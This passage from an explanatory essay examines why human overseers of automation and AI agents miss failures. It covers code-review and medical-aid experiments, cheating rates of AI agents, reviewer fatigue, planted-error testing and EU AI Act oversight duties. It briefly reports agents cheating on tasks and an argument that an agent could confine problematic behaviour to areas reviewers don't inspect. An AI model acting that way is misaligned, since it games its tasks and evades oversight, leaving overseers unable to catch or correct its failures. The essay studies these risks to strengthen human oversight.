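Having a second person monitor the automation may not make a first failure easier to catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants monitored and cross-checked automation while doing other tasks. Some worked alone and others shared the monitoring with a partner. Among those with a partner, some expected the researchers to evaluate only the team's performance, while others expected individual feedback afterwards.

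People who shared the task and did not expect individual feedback made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into shared work when nobody will know who did what. As a result, two people together found no more failures than one person alone.

A 25% reduction would not normally cancel the benefit of a second person. If someone working alone finds 60% of failures, a partner who loafs will find 45%. If two such partners miss failures independently, together they will find 1 − 0.55², or about 70%. Loafing this much would remove the advantage only if people working alone found nearly 90% of failures. Otherwise, partners must have tended to miss the same ones. That would be easy to explain, since they were monitoring the same automation and some failures are probably harder to notice than others.

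Participants who expected individual feedback monitored about as well as people working alone, and their teams found more failures. This did not require feedback during the task, so knowing they would be individually accountable was apparently enough. In the SEEV model, that accountability would raise the value of looking at the automation. It is one of the easier remedies to apply, but the experiments measured detection of automation failures overall, not first failures specifically.

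Accountability can make a pilot more willing to check an instrument, but it can't help if both pilots rely on the same false reading. In that case, separate sources of information would help more than greater effort.

### Does manual skill help?

Operators who are good at doing a task manually should find it easier to recognise when automation gets it wrong. To test this, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, first had people judge, without automation, whether pairs of aircraft would conflict. The same people then supervised automation that partly or fully handled the conflicts. Those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately when the automation failed.

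Manual skill should mainly raise q, the chance that someone recognises a problem when they look at it. It may also reduce hesitation, because people who are usually right about conflicts have better grounds for overruling the automation. If the controller in the invented example above mistook 1% of harmless pairs for conflicts instead of 10%, about 9% of the apparent conflicts that the automation had ignored would be real, instead of 1%.

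Griffiths and colleagues found that manual skill left much of the variation in people's responses unexplained. A skilled controller can still be looking at other aircraft when the automation fails. In the team's later study, most of the variation in whether students caught a failure came from the same student doing differently on different occasions, which an employer cannot prevent by choosing better students.

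The study also does not show that training people in the manual task would have the same benefit. People who judge conflicts well may be more attentive or motivated in general, which could help them supervise automation regardless of their skill. To test this, an experimenter would have to give one group extra training in judging conflicts and another group equally long training in an unrelated task, then compare how the two groups handled a first failure.

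## What does the effect imply for people who oversee AI?

A programmer who reviews the work of an AI coding agent is in much the same position as the operator with the engine monitor. The agent rarely makes errors, and the programmer has other work to do. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking, then ran an experiment on such reviews. One interviewee described a decline like the one in the first-failure theory: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. A third became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

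Organisations depend heavily on such reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

### Errors that survive a careful look

A needle may return to normal before the operator looks, but code usually waits until someone approves it. In the formula for catching a fault, nearly everything therefore depends on q, the chance that the reviewer recognises an error when they look. (Timing matters again if an agent can send emails or delete files without waiting for approval.)

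Errors are also harder to recognise in code than on a gauge. An operator only has to see that a needle is out of range, but faulty code can run, look tidy and pass its tests. To find the fault, a reviewer has to know what the code should do and think of a case where it does something else. The first-failure theory explains why reviewers might stop making that effort, but not why they can still miss errors when they do make it.

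Better displays may not solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the record of an agent's steps. With a typical long display, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

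There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. The two experiments described next are also controlled studies, though their participants were programmers and physicians.

### Code with silent defects

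In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

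Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). Success ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task. In one task, the agent's code should have subtracted refunds from each member's total charges but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The other 43 reviews broke down at different points:

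| What happened | Silent defects left unfixed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but unrelated problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Outright neglect explains only the first row. The general checks are harder to interpret, because someone who only reruns an example may be relying on the agent or may not know what else to try. Skill seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

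Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 unsuccessful reviews, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had no competing task, so a reviewer with a queue of other work would probably catch fewer defects.

### Does one failure prepare people for the next?

Task order varied, so Dissanayake and colleagues could examine what happened after a visible failure. When the next task contained a silent defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after the researchers allowed for task difficulty, but the second figure comes from only six people.

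The first-failure theory predicts that the benefit of experiencing a failure will fade as trust returns. The benefit here appears to have disappeared after a single success, whereas the extra checking in the life-support experiment lasted much longer. If the benefit is that brief, a reviewer of a reliable agent will rarely gain from it, because the next failure will usually come long after the last one.

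However, fading can't explain the whole result. Participants fixed 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure, so if the failure's effect had worn off, they should have fixed about 39% after the intervening task. They fixed only 1 of 11 (9%). If the true rate were 39%, they would fix one or none of 11 about 4% of the time, so the low rate may be due to chance. The 50% rate immediately after a failure is a small improvement on 39%, which could also be due to chance.

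People may also have trusted the automatic checks too much after seeing them catch a defect, and so felt more reassured when the next piece of code passed. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on their position alarm in much the same way.

Learning about their own results seems to have helped participants more. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, so they could find out about any silent defects they had missed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were equally likely to go beyond the required check in both rounds, but their checks improved, and they recognised 54% of the defects in the second round, up from 31%.

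This is the experiment's closest comparison between a first silent failure and a later one, and it favours the theory, though practice may explain part of the gain. The results also led one participant to suspect "a trap in the questions", which would not happen in ordinary work. For about half of the participants, the first silent defect was not strictly a first failure, because they had already encountered a visible one.

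### Physicians with a deteriorating aid

Medical AI poses a further problem, because a physician may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined this in a randomised experiment, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Their 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI aid.

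The researchers told the physicians that the aid had been 96% accurate in testing, but edited its answers so that it got steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the heart sound from a different recording than the audio, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

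The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. By the end, every correct answer required disagreeing with the aid, so they were overriding it fairly often, but random guessing would have scored 50%. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the aid had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed this.

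Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the aid's, and could then change it. This method, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves instead of starting from the machine's suggestion. On the last ten recordings, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the aid's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but it gives no evidence that judging first helps.

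Some physicians answered before seeing the aid's advice, and these unaided answers did not become significantly less accurate as the aid deteriorated. But once the aid's reliability had dropped, the answers physicians gave with its advice were less accurate than the unaided ones. Physicians' confidence fell sooner than their trust in the aid, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves more than they doubted the aid.

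Their doubt could have been reasonable. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the aid is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make errors independently. When they disagree, the physician should expect to be right only 14% of the time. If the aid's true accuracy has dropped to 50%, the physician will actually be right in 80% of disagreements. Forming an opinion first doesn't help someone who misjudges how reliable the aid is.

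The same physician could detect the decline without knowing any of the correct answers, by counting how often they disagree with the aid. They can expect to disagree with a 96% accurate aid on about two recordings in ten, with a 50% accurate aid on five, and with an aid that is always wrong on eight. A hospital could do this far more reliably because it could count disagreements across thousands of cases. Schlicker and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals and developers monitor such systems at scale.

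This experiment does not test the first-failure effect directly, because the aid got one of the first ten recordings wrong, the physicians received no feedback, and the aid's reliability always fell in the same order. It does suggest that when an aid fails silently, reviewers may never reach the last step of the theory, in which discovering a failure leads them to start checking again. The setting was also artificial, since the aid deteriorated unusually fast and the physicians had no patient to examine and no other duties.

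### How long can a clean record run?

A reviewer can go a long time without seeing a failure, even if the agent is known to fail. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, includes how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The lowest rate was 0.8% of runs, or one in 125, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

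If each run independently has a 1 in 125 chance of failing, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (124/125)ⁿ. A reviewer who checks 86 runs therefore has about a 50% chance of seeing none. The table gives the same calculation for two other models in the tracker.

| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of none in 20 runs | Runs with even odds of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
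| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 43% | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 19% | 8 |

To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure at the lowest rate, a reviewer would need 373 runs.

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. A reviewer who recognises only 39%, as participants did with silent defects, has an even chance of noticing no failures in about 220 runs. If they notice none, they will have unknowingly approved about one failure on average.

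The average rate can also hide large differences between tasks. An agent that cheats in 20% of runs on one kind of task, and never on 24 others, has an average of 0.8%. Someone who never assigns that kind of task will never see the agent cheat, however long they use it. When they do assign one, the agent's clean record will be as misleading as the Swedish drivers' half-hour of following another car.

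A new reviewer has never seen the agent fail, even if colleagues have. If ten people each review 86 runs at the lowest failure rate, the team will see about seven failures, but around half the reviewers will see none. Sharing examples could help, though hearing about a failure may not have the same effect as seeing one firsthand.

With each new version of the agent, everyone also faces a first failure again. The new version may have a very different failure rate and may fail in ways that the old one did not. Suppose a reviewer sees 40 runs of each version before the next one replaces it. If one run in 125 fails, the reviewer will encounter no failures in 73% of versions. Reviewers may also carry over their trust from the old version, even though its record may not hold for the new one.

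A reliable agent can still be safer than an unreliable one, even if reviewers miss a larger share of its failures. If an agent fails in 0.8% of runs and reviewers miss every failure, they let through 8 failures per 1,000 runs. If it fails in 8% of runs and they catch half, they let through 40.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The first-failure theory is about attention, which can return quickly once people have a reason to watch closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents for a long time erodes the skills people need to oversee them. That loss would be harder to reverse than a lapse in attention.

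Their argument starts from the premise that people need to supervise running agents, because no test can cover everything a flexible agent might do. But agents produce plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them, and they repeatedly ask for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also get less practice doing the work themselves, so they become less able to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

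Poor oversight may then affect how agents behave. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, a tired reviewer who approves a confident, easily skimmed summary helps train the agent to write more like it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what reviewers won't inspect could confine its problematic behaviour to those areas. Either process would make failures more likely to be silent.

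If they are right, an operator may check more after discovering a first failure and still miss the next one. In the formula, a clean record reduces how often people look, while lost skill reduces q. In the air traffic experiments, people with better manual skill handled automation failures better, so losing skill would plausibly matter.

The evidence that agents cause such a loss is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own reports and on research on AI use in general, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' experience with AI agents and how many defects they fixed. This is weak evidence against a large effect, but with 36 participants the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one, and the heaviest users may have started with different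 skills.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent acts and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. They also reject the objection that better tools will solve the problem, arguing that explanations may be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no interface prevents fatigue. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support this second argument, since their new display made people faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate.

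Another objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgement of the same tired reviewers. Their response is a good reason not to rely on approval ratings alone. It is less persuasive as an argument that oversight must always get worse, because developers can also test agents without relying on tired users.

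### Giving people less to review

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep people involved, but they treat human attention as scarce. Under their proposal, organisations would limit what an agent may do without approval, let software check whatever needs no human judgement, and present related changes together. Reviewers would take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do some of the work without AI.

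The heart-sound experiment illustrates one reason to give overseers a narrower role. On the first ten recordings, the aid was right 90% of the time, but the physicians using it were right only 81% of the time. Having a person decide every case reduced accuracy while the aid was working. The physicians' involvement was worthwhile only when the aid failed, and most of them did not notice when it did.

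Choosing the right cases for human review can also save a lot of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same 76% reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%. Perhaps the second system better indicated which cases it would get wrong.

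If people see only the cases that an agent or an automatic check refers to them, they will never see silent failures, the errors that neither detected. Reviewing a random sample as well would help to reveal a problem, but would not prevent most of the harm. For example, 10,000 runs with a failure rate of 0.8% would include 80 failures. A 5% sample would contain about four of them, and reviewers who recognise 39% of the failures they see would find one or two.

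Automatic checks can also make people less careful about whatever the checks leave out. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study assumed the code was correct because it had passed the checks, although the researchers had warned that they were incomplete. The air traffic display that highlighted conflicts had a similar effect when it failed.

An organisation could plant known errors in an agent's work so that reviewers encounter failures more often. Suppose an agent fails once in 125 runs and the organisation adds an error to one output in 25. The chance that 86 outputs contain no error of either kind falls from 50% to under 2%. The organisation would also learn what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends using such tests to set thresholds at which the machine must defer.

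Planted errors have drawbacks. Someone has to make sure none reaches a customer, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that tracking reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to spot only the kinds of error the organisation plants, as happened when students practised with automation failures.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's, but this did not help the physicians. It may work better where people can gather more evidence to settle a disagreement, or where they know how reliable the AI currently is. For now, an organisation that adopts it should measure whether it helps.

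### What EU law requires of oversight

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

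- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

These duties do not apply yet. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and border control, an amendment moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. The later date would probably apply to an aid for classifying heart sounds, but neither date would apply to most coding agents.

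Article 14 addresses the risk that a person can be present and still rely too much on the machine. But awareness of automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it, as the warnings in the life-support experiment showed. The duty to make monitoring possible is more promising, because it could include showing reviewers how reliable the system has recently been.

The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that "effective" oversight is still hard to define and that compliance tests will be complex to develop. Planting errors could be one such test if the errors include silent failures and some reviewers encounter them only after a long run without errors.

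For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt. Separate verification should reduce social loafing, but it will help less if both people compare the same poor photograph with the same wrong match.
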